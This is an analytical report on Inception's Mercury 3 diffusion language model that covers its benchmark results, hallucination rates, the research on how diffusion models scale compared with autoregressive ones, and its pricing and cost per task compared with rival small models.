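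In the other test, GDP.xlsx, models must trace evidence through spreadsheet workbooks and give answers a professional could rely on. According to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, GPT-6 Luna scored 14.9 percent at maximum effort. GPT-6.1 Sol, a more capable OpenAI model, scored 22 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 38.3 percent at high effort.

Luna failed most of the work on both tests. If Mercury 3 matched Luna, it would be a useful assistant for short, well-defined jobs, but people could not rely on it to handle a difficult spreadsheet without supervision.

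### The TinyFish web test

The most specific result in the text of Inception's announcement comes from a customer, TinyFish, which makes web agents. TinyFish ran Mercury 3 on 50 tasks from Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites. The agent worked on the live sites, using the same software as TinyFish's own product. Co-founder Shuhao Zhang told Inception that Mercury 3 completed 50 percent of the tasks, "significantly more than GPT-6.1-Sol", but did not give Sol's score.

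Fifty tasks is a small sample. If Mercury 3 completed 25 of them, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 7.1 percentage points

and a 95 percent interval extends about twice that far on each side. The Wilson formula, which works better for small samples, gives a range from about 37 to 63 percent. Mercury 3's true success rate on tasks like these could therefore be anywhere from a little over a third to nearly two-thirds.

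It is unclear whether Zhang meant "significantly" in the statistical sense. If we treat the two models' results as independent samples, Sol would have had to complete 15 tasks or fewer for the difference to pass the usual 5 percent threshold. But both models presumably attempted the same 50 tasks, which allows a more sensitive test. With that test, the difference would pass the threshold if Mercury 3 completed every task that Sol did plus six more. So Sol's score could have been as high as 38 percent or well below 30, a difference that would matter to a buyer.

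The result is also surprising because GPT-6.1 Sol scores far above Mercury 3 on ARC Prize's tests of unfamiliar problems, with 94.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 96.37 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Something specific to TinyFish's set-up probably held Sol back. TinyFish may have run it at low effort, set a time limit that favoured the faster model, or used software that suits Mercury 3 better. A time limit would be a good reason to prefer Mercury 3, because people give up on slow agents, but the result would then reflect speed rather than capability.

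Zhang added that Mercury 3 used as many tokens and steps as a frontier model, so it did not succeed by making many more attempts. The test is good evidence that Mercury 3 can operate real websites to some extent. But the model failed half the time, so a business would need a way to notice the failures.

Three other early customers praised the model's quality without giving scores. Michael Tong of RevisionDojo, a study service, said it was at least as good as the models his company had used before. Michael Gribben of Lorikeet, which makes customer-support agents, said it did better than other models on Lorikeet's own tests and with real customers. Kuan Zou of the search company Octen said it had the best balance of speed and quality among the fast models he tried. These remarks show that the model suits some businesses, but Inception chose which customers to quote, so readers can't tell how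 many others were dissatisfied.

### What outsiders have measured for Mercury 2.5

Artificial Analysis does not yet list Mercury 3, so its results for Mercury 2.5 are the closest broad evidence. OpenRouter's Mercury 2.5 page combines scores from Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, a testing firm that focuses on professional work.

| Test | Tester | What it covers | Mercury 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | composite score | 12.3 |
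| AA-LCR | Artificial Analysis | reasoning over long documents | 71.7% |
| SciCode | Artificial Analysis | scientific programming | 38.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Artificial Analysis | very difficult expert questions | 11.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | both | multi-step jobs on a computer's command line | 0.0% |
| Vals Index | Vals AI | composite score | 8.9% |
| LegalBench | Vals AI | legal reasoning questions | 83.1% |
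| Finance Agent | Vals AI | financial research | 18.9% |
| Legal Research Bench | Vals AI | legal research | 4.3% |
| Tax Agent Bench | Vals AI | tax work | 2.5% |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Vals AI | multi-step legal work | 0.0% |

Mercury 2.5 did well when it was given all the material and needed to produce a single answer, but very badly when it had to plan and carry out a long piece of work. The legal tests show this most clearly because they all cover the same subject. It scored 83.1 percent on LegalBench, 4.3 percent on legal research and zero on Harvey's agent tasks. A law firm could reasonably use such a model to sort clauses into categories, but not to prepare a case.

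Two testers separately recorded a score of zero on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. Inception promotes Mercury 2.5 for "coding subagents", which handle small parts of a larger job under another model's direction. A model could be useful in that role and still fail every full job in the benchmark.

Mercury 2.5 also scored 0.0 percent on GDPval-AA, a test of real-world work tasks, but it may still have completed some of them. Artificial Analysis compares models' work and gives each model a rating like a chess player's. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a score of zero means a rating of about 500 or less.

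The tests are hard, and most inexpensive models do poorly on them. The median Intelligence Index score for models in Mercury 2.5's price class was 13. Mercury 2.5, which Artificial Analysis ranked 91st of 175, was exceptionally fast but otherwise ordinary for its price.

It is hard to tell from outside results how much Mercury 3 improves on this. Of the two models, ARC Prize lists only Mercury 3 and Artificial Analysis lists only Mercury 2.5. Mercury 3 is larger, and its ARC-AGI-2 score suggests that it reasons well. Outside scores on Terminal-Bench and the agent tests would be the most useful, because Mercury 2.5 was weakest on those tests and Inception now claims that Mercury 3 is strong on them.

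### The gain that Inception announced for Mercury 2.5

Inception said in September that Mercury 2.5 was 40 percent more intelligent than Mercury 2. The newer model's description on OpenRouter gives the gain as more than 10 points. These figures imply that Mercury 2 scored at least about 25 on whatever scale Inception used, and Mercury 2.5 at least about 35.

Artificial Analysis's figures don't show a gain close to that size. One snapshot of its overview of Inception's models lists scores of 12 for Mercury 2.5 and 11 for Mercury 2. The scores are rounded, so the true gain could be anywhere from zero to 19 percent. In another snapshot, Mercury 2.5 scores lower than Mercury 2, at 12 versus 14.

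Scores from different snapshots are not comparable because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index. But both models appear in each snapshot, and neither snapshot shows a 40 percent gain. Inception's figure may still be correct for the tests it chose. The scores of 11 to 14 suggest a much harder set of tests, and when both models score near zero on several of them, an improvement on the easier ones barely changes the total.

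Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the current version of the index, 5.0.1, which has nine tests. This version keeps Terminal-Bench 4.0 but drops SciCode and AA-LCR, two tests on which Mercury 2.5 had some of its better results. If Mercury 3 gets a score on this version, the difference between that score and Mercury 2.5's 12.3 should not be read as progress.

The earlier step from the 2025 Mercury model to Mercury 2 is easier to check, because one tester ran both on the same categories of NC-Bench, a benchmark that includes creative writing and text editing. Mercury scored 79.50 percent and Mercury 2 scored 83.85 percent. The largest improvement was in following rules, from 39.68 to 54.41 percent. Reasoning rose from 85.96 to 92.03 percent, while creative writing fell slightly, from 69.99 to 68.31 percent.

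### How often it guesses

Language models sometimes present false information as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test made up of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers incorrectly instead of declining.

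Mercury 2.5's accuracy was 22.7 percent. Its non-hallucination rate was 19.7 percent, so its hallucination rate was 80.3 percent. For every 1,000 questions, that works out as follows:

- 227 correct answers
- 621 wrong answers
- 152 questions on which it declined to answer

When Mercury 2.5 did answer, it was right only about 27 percent of the time. Artificial Analysis combines right and wrong answers into an index from −100 to 100, where zero means equal numbers of each. By that method, Mercury 2.5 would score about −39.

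The questions are difficult, and an ordinary user would see a much lower error rate. The bigger concern for a business is that the model so rarely declined to answer. A small model can't store every fact, but a developer can train it to decline when its answer would be a guess. Mercury 3's greater size may help it store more facts, but won't by itself make it more likely to decline when it lacks the answer. A customer-support agent built on either model should get its facts from documents in the prompt, because Mercury 2.5 scored much better on long documents.

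Mercury 2 scored 92.60 percent in NC-Bench's hallucination category, which looks more reassuring. But "hallucination" can refer to several different failures, such as adding details that are not in a supplied text, so this score is weak evidence of how Mercury 2 would do on AA-Omniscience.

For sorting and classification, Inception's Mercury Decide offers a partial remedy. According to its OpenRouter description, the model returns a probability with every choice, so a program can pass doubtful cases to a person. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. A customer can check them by testing whether about 90 percent of the choices the model marks as 90 percent certain are right.

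### Safety tests

The outside results don't make up for the lack of a safety report from Inception. ARC Prize measures how well a model solves puzzles. TinyFish counted completed tasks, which doesn't show whether an agent also did something its user had not asked for.

Vals AI gave Mercury 2.5 a score of 45.5 percent on CyberBench, one of the model's better results on professional tests. CyberBench measures skill in cybersecurity, not how often the model would refuse to use that skill for an attacker. Testing that would require a set of harmful requests, some of them disguised, and a count of how many the model fulfils. A second set, of harmless requests on similar subjects, would show whether the model refuses too much. Large developers routinely run these tests, which are cheap to run on a model this fast.

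### Does it use a million tokens well?

Inception's announcement gives the size of Mercury 3's context window but doesn't include a test of how well the model uses it. A model that accepts a million tokens can still overlook a sentence, or find two relevant passages and fail to connect them.

The nearest evidence is Mercury 2.5's score of 71.7 percent on AA-LCR, its second-best result in the table. This is a good sign that its method of handling long prompts works, though the model still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. The test's documents had to fit into Mercury 2.5's window of 260,000 tokens, so the result isn't evidence of how Mercury 3 handles the other 740,000 tokens it accepts.

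Artificial Analysis now classes AA-LCR as a legacy test, so Mercury 3 may never get a score on it. A prospective customer could instead test the model on documents with known answers, asking the same questions with 100,000, 300,000 and 900,000 tokens of surrounding text and moving the relevant passages to the beginning, middle and end. Some questions should require combining evidence from two places, which is much harder than finding one unusual sentence. If accuracy falls sharply at 300,000 tokens, that is the practical size of the window for that customer, and it would be better to search the documents first and send the model only the relevant pages.

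## Does Mercury 3 show that text diffusion scales?

After Mercury 1, it was unclear whether diffusion language models could grow large enough to compete with autoregressive ones on complex work. Inception says Mercury 3 shows they can. Total parameters rose more than 40-fold from Mercury 1, scores on standard benchmarks tripled from Mercury 1 Mini, and speed stayed the same. Inception concludes that "the scaling laws that drove progress in autoregressive models hold for diffusion too".

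Text diffusion probably does scale, but the best evidence for this comes from academic experiments, not from Mercury 3. In those experiments, diffusion models needed several times as much training compute as autoregressive models to predict text equally well, a disadvantage that Inception doesn't mention.

### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources spent on training it. The usual form is

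L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss (how badly the model predicts text), C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their results. For the autoregressive models that Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained, a was 40.95 and b was 0.0618. With those values, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 13 percent. The law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so a developer can use cheap small models to estimate what an expensive large one will gain.

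Researchers usually find the line as follows:

1. Fix a compute budget, such as 10^19 operations.
2. Train models of several sizes on that budget. Compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model twice as large gets half as much text.
3. Plot loss against size. The smallest models lack capacity and the largest have seen too little text, so the curve is U-shaped. Record its lowest point.
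4. Repeat this for other budgets and fit a line through the lowest points.

To compare diffusion with autoregression, they do all of this once for each method, with the same data and as similar a network as possible. The compute multiple is the compute diffusion needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute autoregression needs to reach the same loss. A multiple of 16 means that if an autoregressive model costs $1 million to train, a diffusion model with the same loss costs $16 million.

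### Why a series of products can't establish one

Between Mercury 1 and Mercury 3, Inception changed the data, training methods and use of reasoning as well as the model's size. Reasoning alone can raise scores a great deal. In the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, one model scored 50.8 percent on the AIME 2026 mathematics problems without reasoning and 69.1 percent with it, using the same weights.

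The threefold gain is measured from Mini, but the 40-fold growth in size may be measured from the larger of the two original models. If so, the growth in size from Mini was more than 40-fold.

A tripled benchmark score is also hard to interpret. Going from 10 to 30 percent cuts the error rate from 90 to 70 percent, while going from 30 to 90 percent cuts it from 70 to 10. Developers can also tune models for well-known tests. In Google DeepMind's tests, Mercury 2 scored 98.2 percent on HumanEval, a public programming benchmark, but 79.1 percent on Natural2Code, which Google keeps private. Google's DiffusionGemma scored 94.5 and 94.0 percent. Google's test may favour its own models, but the size of Mercury 2's gap is a reason for caution about gains on "standard benchmarks".

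Parameter count doesn't determine training compute either. Assuming every parameter is active, compute rose 40-fold from Mercury 1 to Mercury 3 if Inception trained both on the same amount of text, and 1,600-fold if it increased the text in proportion to the parameters. Under the autoregressive law above, a 40-fold increase lowers the loss by about 20 percent and a 1,600-fold increase lowers it by about 37 percent.

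A model's total parameter count can also grow while the computation per token shrinks. *LLaDA MoE v2* (Zhu, Xu et al., 2026) describes a diffusion model with 30 billion parameters that uses only 3 billion for any one token. It has nearly four times as many parameters as the original LLaDA, which uses all 8 billion for every token, but does less than half as much arithmetic per token. The paper's experiments also suggest that the extra parameters are useful. With computation per token held fixed, adding experts generally lowered the loss, and the benefit grew with the compute budget. If Mercury 3 has this design, it could explain part of the rise in scores as well as the steady speed.

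Inception also hasn't said whether it trained Mercury 3 from scratch. Developers made several diffusion models, including DiffusionGemma, by converting autoregressive models. If Inception did the same, much of Mercury 3's ability came from autoregressive training, and the model's success would be weak evidence of how well diffusion training scales.

Mercury 3 shows that a diffusion model can be good enough to compete commercially with the small models of OpenAI and Anthropic, which was in doubt two years ago. To support the stronger claim that text diffusion scales, Inception could publish the losses of a family of models that differ only in size and training compute.

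### How much more compute diffusion needs

*Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports the first controlled comparison of masked diffusion and autoregressive models, which LLaDA's developers made a few months before LLaDA. They trained both kinds on text from the same collection of 627 billion tokens, with budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 operations. The networks differed only in the mask symbol and the rule that stops an autoregressive model from looking ahead. The loss fell at about the same rate for both kinds as compute increased, but at every budget diffusion needed about 16 times the compute to match the autoregressive loss.

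The gap looked smaller on practical tests. A diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters beat TinyLlama, an autoregressive model of the same size trained with the same compute, on four of eight language-understanding benchmarks. In a conversation test, a diffusion model matched an autoregressive model of the same size and wrote 1.4 times as fast, but it had 16 times as much training.

The figure of 16 became the standard argument against training large diffusion models from scratch. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues revisited it with about 1,700 models. Inception co-founder Kuleshov is a co-author and would benefit from a lower figure, but the team published every model's loss, so others can check the fits.

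Part of the gap came from how researchers had measured it. The usual diffusion loss is only an upper bound, averaged over random orders. But if the model always reveals its most confident prediction next, the visible tokens determine which position that is, so each text has only one possible order, and its probability is a simple product:

p(text) = p(first token revealed) × p(second | first) × p(third | first two) × …

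This is exact, like the probability from an autoregressive model. Rescoring the same models this way reduced the multiple from 17.8 to 12.8. The remaining reductions came from changing the models, first to generate text in blocks and then to split the network into one part that processes finished text and another that fills in the current block.

| Diffusion model | Block size (tokens) | Compute needed, relative to autoregressive |
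|---|---|---|
| Plain masked, usual upper bound | whole text | 17.8× |
| Plain masked, exact score | whole text | 12.8× |
| Block diffusion, one network | 32 | 9.6× |
| Block diffusion, divided network | 32 | 7.8× |
| Block diffusion, divided network | 16 | 6.3× |
| Block diffusion, divided network | 8 | 4.6× |
| Block diffusion, divided network | 4 | 3.0× |

The lowest figures come from models that write in blocks of four, which limits their speed to four tokens per pass. The exact score is for a model that reveals one token at a time, so it leaves out the additional errors a model will make when it fills in several at once. For a very fast model, the gap could therefore be wider than the table shows.

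However, the comparison's batch size may be unfair to diffusion. Zhu and colleagues found that at 10^20 operations their diffusion models trained best with about 3.4 million tokens per batch, compared with about 1 million under a published scaling law for autoregressive models. They suggest that this is because diffusion models learn only from the masked tokens, about half of the total. Wang and colleagues followed the 2024 study and used batches of about half a million tokens for every model, which is small for both kinds but further from the best value for diffusion. Zhu and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models, so the best batch size for Wang and colleagues' models may differ.

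Wang and colleagues also tested their scaling laws on larger runs, training autoregressive and block diffusion models with three times the largest budget used to fit the laws. The loss was about 1.1 percent higher than predicted for both kinds of model, but the difference between them was almost exactly as predicted. Improvements in loss also came with higher accuracy on eight benchmarks.

All of these budgets are small by commercial standards. By the formula above, training LLaDA MoE v2 took about 4 × 10^23 operations, some 4,000 times the largest budget in the fits. The gap might change at larger budgets. With exact scoring, the loss of plain masked diffusion fell slightly faster than the autoregressive loss, and extending both lines to 10^24 operations would reduce the multiple from 12.8 to about 7. Wang and colleagues warn against such extrapolation, saying that the slopes hold only for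 the range they tested.

### What researchers still disagree about

Results differ for other kinds of noise. According to Wang and colleagues, *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) puts the multiple at 23 for random-token noise, the kind DiffusionGemma uses, and a separate study puts it at 20 for continuous noise. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) is more favourable to random tokens. It covers 510 training runs with five types of noise, on models of 25 million to 570 million parameters. All five types performed about equally when compute was the limit, but random tokens did best when the amount of text was the limit. The paper suggests that random-token diffusion might eventually scale better than autoregression.

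The two results could both be true, since a method can start further behind and improve faster. The studies also used different data and network settings, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the noise.

Researchers also disagree on how to spend a larger compute budget. Under Zhu and colleagues' law, a developer with 100 times as much compute should use about 9 times as much computation per token and 11 times as much text. Under the three earlier laws they list for diffusion models without experts, the developer should use only about 5 to 9 times as much text and a correspondingly larger model.

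The July 2026 survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* still lists as an open question whether diffusion scales comparably to autoregression when data is plentiful. Inception says it has answered this question with Mercury 3.

### When text is scarce

In most of these comparisons, the models were trained on each text only once. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether diffusion needs 16 times as much compute or 16 times as much fresh text. They trained 100 models of each kind on only 25, 50 or 100 million different tokens, repeating the data up to 800 times.

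Autoregressive models were better at first, then began to memorise the training text and got worse on new text. Diffusion models kept improving and overtook them. With 100 million tokens, autoregressive models did best after 50 passes through the data, and diffusion models did best after 500.

A formula from earlier work on repeated data expresses the difference:

D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))

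U is the number of unique tokens, and E is the number of passes through them. D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would have been equally useful, and R measures how slowly repeated text loses its value. R was about 15 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion models. Training for 100 passes on 100 million tokens is therefore as useful as training on 1.6 billion fresh tokens for an autoregressive model, and 9.1 billion for a diffusion model.

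The likely reason is that masking gives a diffusion model different gaps to fill each time it trains on the same text, while an autoregressive model predicts the same words from the same preceding words every time.

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same crossover at a larger scale. A diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook a matched autoregressive model within a training budget of about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 150 passes over 10 billion unique tokens of Python code. The crossover came later with more unique data or higher-quality data, and earlier with larger models.

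Researchers disagree about whether the gain comes from diffusion itself. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of it to randomly hiding tokens, which developers can also do when training an autoregressive model. The paper reports that autoregressive models trained with this kind of randomness, or with a penalty on large parameter values, could do as well as diffusion models or better. Ni and colleagues had also added noise to autoregressive training, and found that it helped but did not close the gap. The outcome may depend on how carefully each team tuned its autoregressive models.

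The dispute has limited bearing on Mercury 3 because Inception trained even its first models on trillions of tokens, and general web text is not yet so scarce that developers must repeat it hundreds of times. Prabhudesai and colleagues mention robotics and healthcare as fields where data is already the limit. They also cite a projection that developers could use up the public supply of human-written text by 2028, which would make the advantage relevant to general models.

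### Other large diffusion language models

The strongest public evidence that diffusion works at scale may be LLaDA MoE v2, from Renmin University and Ant Group. Zhu and colleagues trained it from scratch on 23.5 trillion tokens and compared it with Qwen3, an autoregressive model with the same total and active parameter counts, trained on 36 trillion. Before any instruction training, LLaDA MoE v2 scored lower than Qwen3 on 14 of 15 benchmarks, often narrowly. It scored 78.0 percent against Qwen3's 81.4 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and 50.0 against 52.4 on the programming test HumanEval. The gap was much wider on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, at 31.9 against 49.2.

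If diffusion needed 16 times the compute in practice, a model with about two-thirds of Qwen3's training should have fallen much further behind. However, the two teams used different data, and Zhu and colleagues could draw on more than an extra year of research on training methods. The comparison is a good sign for diffusion but can't replace a controlled one.

Ant Group had already reached 100 billion parameters in December 2025. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which was made by converting an autoregressive model. Google DeepMind later tested its successor, LLaDA 2.1 Flash. It scored 80.0 percent on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, well above the much smaller DiffusionGemma, but only 45.0 percent on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where DiffusionGemma scored 96.3 percent. A model that can solve competition problems should do better on school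 mathematics, so the low score may reflect the fast setting Google used or a problem with answer formats.

LLaDA2.0's 100 billion parameters also give a clue to Mercury's size. In September Inception called Mercury 2.5 the largest diffusion language model it knew of. If it was counting LLaDA2.0, Mercury 2.5 has more than 100 billion parameters in total, and Mercury 3 presumably has more still. Hiner's guess of a fairly small model would then be wrong. But Inception may have left out converted models such as LLaDA2.0.

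Smaller models trained from scratch are improving too. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA with a better average score than earlier models of its type. ByteDance also introduced a diffusion language model, Seed Diffusion, in 2025.

Google has worked on text diffusion since at least May 2025, when it previewed an experimental model called Gemini Diffusion. Willison (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, recalls timing the model at 857 tokens per second and says Google announced nothing more about it until DiffusionGemma came out in June 2026.

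*DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), written for Google, says that the new model's overall quality is lower than that of standard Gemma 4 and recommends Gemma 4 for applications that need maximum quality. Google DeepMind's measurements show where the two models differ. All the models in the table used reasoning, with Mercury 2 at high effort.

| Test | What it covers | Gemma 4 (autoregressive) | DiffusionGemma | Mercury 2 |
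|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 96.7% | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| IFEval | following instructions | 98.7% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | broad knowledge | 82.6% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 82.3% | 73.2% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | difficult reasoning | 64.8% | 47.6% | 48.9% |
| Tau2 Retail | customer-service agent | 85.5% | 71.5% | — |
| Tau2 Telecom | technical-support agent | 43.0% | 28.1% | — |

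DiffusionGemma nearly matches Gemma 4 on easy tests but falls well behind on difficult reasoning and agent work. Some of the gap comes from shorter reasoning. DiffusionGemma averaged about 4,000 tokens per task across seven benchmarks, against 7,200 for Gemma 4. Google DeepMind also points to its decision to convert an autoregressive model, which meant that DiffusionGemma skipped diffusion pretraining and inherited an architecture and data mixture chosen for autoregression.

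Mercury 2 is similarly weak on difficult reasoning, but it beat Gemma 4 on AIME 2026 (91.7 to 88.3 percent) and LiveCodeBench (79.4 to 77.1). Diffusion models can therefore compete with a good autoregressive model in mathematics and programming. But Gemma 4 is a small open model, and nobody has yet shown a diffusion model that competes with the strongest systems.

### Will diffusion reach the frontier?

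Inception's founders expect diffusion to compete on quality as well as speed. Soon after the first Mercury's release, Ermon told Brodsky, in *Diffusion models challenge GPT as next-generation AI emerges*, that diffusion models "will also set the bar for quality". In the same article, Benjamin Hoover, a research engineer at IBM, predicted that most people would start switching to diffusion within two or three years. Most language models are still autoregressive, though the three years he allowed don't end until about early 2028. Hiner thinks diffusion models could match conventional frontier models within a year of Mercury 3's release, but accepts that they may remain a niche product for real-time uses.

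Kuleshov and colleagues make the most developed case for diffusion. They argue that the methods that win usually make the best use of the available hardware. The Transformer replaced earlier networks partly because it could process a whole training text in parallel, and diffusion makes it possible to write text in parallel too. Writing speed also matters more than it used to, because recent progress has depended on long reasoning and on reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many trial answers and learns from their scores. A faster model could reason for longer in the same time and learn from more trials. A diffusion model can also use more compute on a hard question by taking more denoising steps.

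The weak point in this argument is that developers can generate trial answers in large batches, where diffusion can lose its speed advantage. Diffusion might still help when a few very long answers delay the rest of a batch. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that fast generation lowers the quality of the trial answers, and that the probability of an answer, which many reinforcement learning methods need, is hard to compute for a diffusion model. They also say that nobody has yet trained a diffusion model with as many parameters, as much compute and as much data as the leading autoregressive models.

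Google presents diffusion as a more specialised tool. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag aim DiffusionGemma at researchers and developers who need quick responses on their own hardware, for example to edit a passage in place. They say diffusion can cost more to run in busy cloud services. They also recommend it for material with no natural left-to-right order, such as protein sequences. On Sudoku, a simple example of such material, DiffusionGemma solved none of the test puzzles at first, but 84 percent after a small amount of extra training.

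Diffusion has already reached a large scale in biology. Kuleshov and colleagues describe ESM3, a protein model with up to 100 billion parameters. Biologists often want a sequence with a particular property, and a model that can revise the whole sequence is well suited to finding one.

A model can also combine the two methods. DiffusionGemma can write either way, so Google DeepMind suggests choosing the method for each request. Such a model could use diffusion when one person is waiting for an answer, and write one token at a time when the server is busy or the task is difficult.

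## What does it cost, and where does the speed matter?

The standard price of Mercury 3 is $0.20 for a million tokens of input and $0.70 for a million tokens of output. Inception halved both prices at launch, to $0.10 and $0.35. It also takes 90 percent off cached input, which is text at the start of a prompt that its servers processed for an earlier request.

Mercury 3 is cheap for its class only with the launch discount. Hiner reported that the discounted model cost the same as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 for input and 35 percent less for output. The output saving is 30 percent, because Hiner's figure implies a rival price of about $0.54, while OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives $0.50 for Luna, and Anthropic charges the same for Haiku. Without the discount, Mercury 3 costs twice as much as either rival for input and 40 percent more for output.

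| Model | Input ($ per million tokens) | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 3, standard price | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Mercury 3, launch price | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna, long prompts | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.01 at best | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | 0.50 | 0.05 at best | 2.50 |
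| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |

Inception gave no end date for the discount, and OpenRouter still listed Mercury 3 at the launch price on 5 November. Ermon told Hiner that Inception was working on developments that could let it make the launch price permanent within weeks. Mercury 2.5 still had its 80 percent launch discount on 5 November, eight weeks after its release, and cost $0.04 for input and $0.15 for output. That older model is by far the cheapest of the group for jobs it can do.

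The models rank differently on price when prompts are long. Haiku's prices rise fivefold once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. Luna's also rise, probably at 272,000 tokens, the threshold that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives for the company's largest model. Inception announced the same pricing for prompts of any length. A 150,000-token prompt with a 2,000-token answer would cost 8.0 cents on Haiku, 3.1 cents on Mercury 3 at the standard price and 1.6 cents on Luna. Above Luna's threshold, Luna and Mercury 3 cost almost the same.

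A low price used to be a bigger part of Inception's appeal. Mercury 2 cost $0.25 and $0.75 (Inception's *Models, Endpoints, and Pricing*) when Haiku 4.5 cost $1 and $5 (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*). Rivals then cut their prices, while Inception's hardly changed. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5.6 Luna to $0.20 and $1.20 in July, and GPT-6 Luna costs half as much again or less. In September Inception was still advertising "up to 70% lower cost per task" than speed-optimised rivals. With equal token use and short prompts, Mercury 3 can now save at most 30 percent against Luna or Haiku, and only at the launch price.

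### Cost per task

A buyer pays for finished work, and the price per token is only one part of that cost:

cost per completed task = (new input × price + cached input × price + output × price) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Models need different numbers of tokens for the same job. At its standard price, Mercury 3's output costs less than Luna's if it writes fewer than 71 percent as many tokens. That is possible, since Mercury 2.5 used less than half the median number of tokens for comparable models on the Intelligence Index. Tokens also differ in size. Haiku 5.5 needs about 30 percent more of them than Haiku 4.5 did for the same text, so its $0.50 price is equivalent to about $0.65 in Haiku 4.5's tokens.

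Failures also raise the cost. A model that completes half its tasks, as Mercury 3 did in TinyFish's web test, needs two attempts on average for each success. GPT-6.1 Sol costs ten times as much for new input and 14 times as much for output, so with equal token use Mercury 3 would still cost less per completed task even if Sol never failed. This calculation leaves out the cost of finding out which attempts failed, which can be the largest cost.

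Caching matters most for agents, because an agent usually resends the whole history of its work with every call. OpenRouter notes that caching and discounts often bring the price customers pay well below the list price.

### An agent that makes 30 calls

Suppose an agent researches a question on the web in 30 calls, each of which depends on the result of the last. It starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions. Each call generates 500 tokens and opens a page that adds another 1,500, so every prompt is 2,000 tokens longer than the one before. Over the whole job, the model reads

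5,000 + 7,000 + 9,000 + … + 63,000 = 1,020,000 tokens

and writes 15,000. Only 63,000 of the input tokens are new. The other 957,000 are repeats that the cache can supply. At Mercury 3's standard price, the job costs

0.063 × $0.20 + 0.957 × $0.02 + 0.015 × $0.70 = $0.042

The table compares the three models, assuming a one-second wait for the first token of every call. The speeds are Inception's figure for Mercury 3, Willison's slower timing for Haiku 5.5, and Artificial Analysis's measurement of the previous Luna.

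| Model | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Output speed (tokens per second) | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 3, standard price | 21.5 cents | 4.2 cents | 1,068 | 44 s |
| Mercury 3, launch price | 10.7 cents | 2.1 cents | 1,068 | 44 s |
| GPT-6 Luna | 11.0 cents | 2.5 cents | 126 | 149 s |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 11.0 cents | 2.3 cents | 219 | 98 s |

(Luna's cached cost includes OpenAI's 25 percent surcharge for storing new text in the cache. Haiku's assumes the full 90 percent saving and no surcharge.)

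Caching cuts the bill to about a fifth, which is a bigger difference than switching between any of these three models makes. Without caching, input accounts for 95 percent of Mercury 3's cost, so the discount on output has little effect on the total.

Mercury 3 generates text nearly five times as fast as Haiku but finishes the job only 2.2 times as fast, because both totals include 30 seconds of waiting for first tokens. If each web page also took two seconds to load, the totals would be 104 and 158 seconds, and Mercury 3 would be only 1.5 times as fast. If more reasoning raised the output to 2,000 tokens per call, with no loading time, Mercury 3 would take 86 seconds and Haiku 304. The exact output speed matters less. Mercury 3 would finish the original job in 49 seconds instead of 44 if it ran at 770 tokens per second, the speed Artificial Analysis measured for Mercury 2.5.

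At the standard price, Mercury 3 costs 1.9 cents more than Haiku and saves 54 seconds, or about two cents for each minute saved. Someone who earns $30 an hour is paid 50 cents a minute, so the extra cost is trivial if that person is waiting for the answer. The time saved has no value if the agent runs overnight, and the rivals become even cheaper because Anthropic takes 50 percent off batched work and OpenAI also has half-price rates for Luna.

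Long chains of calls also magnify small differences in reliability. If one wrong step ruins a 30-step job, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 74 percent of its jobs, while one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes only 55 percent. Technical failures also add up. At the 1.5 percent failure rate that Artificial Analysis recorded for Mercury 2.5, about 36 percent of 30-call jobs would have to resend at least one request. OpenRouter had only one provider for that model, so it could not switch a failed request to another.

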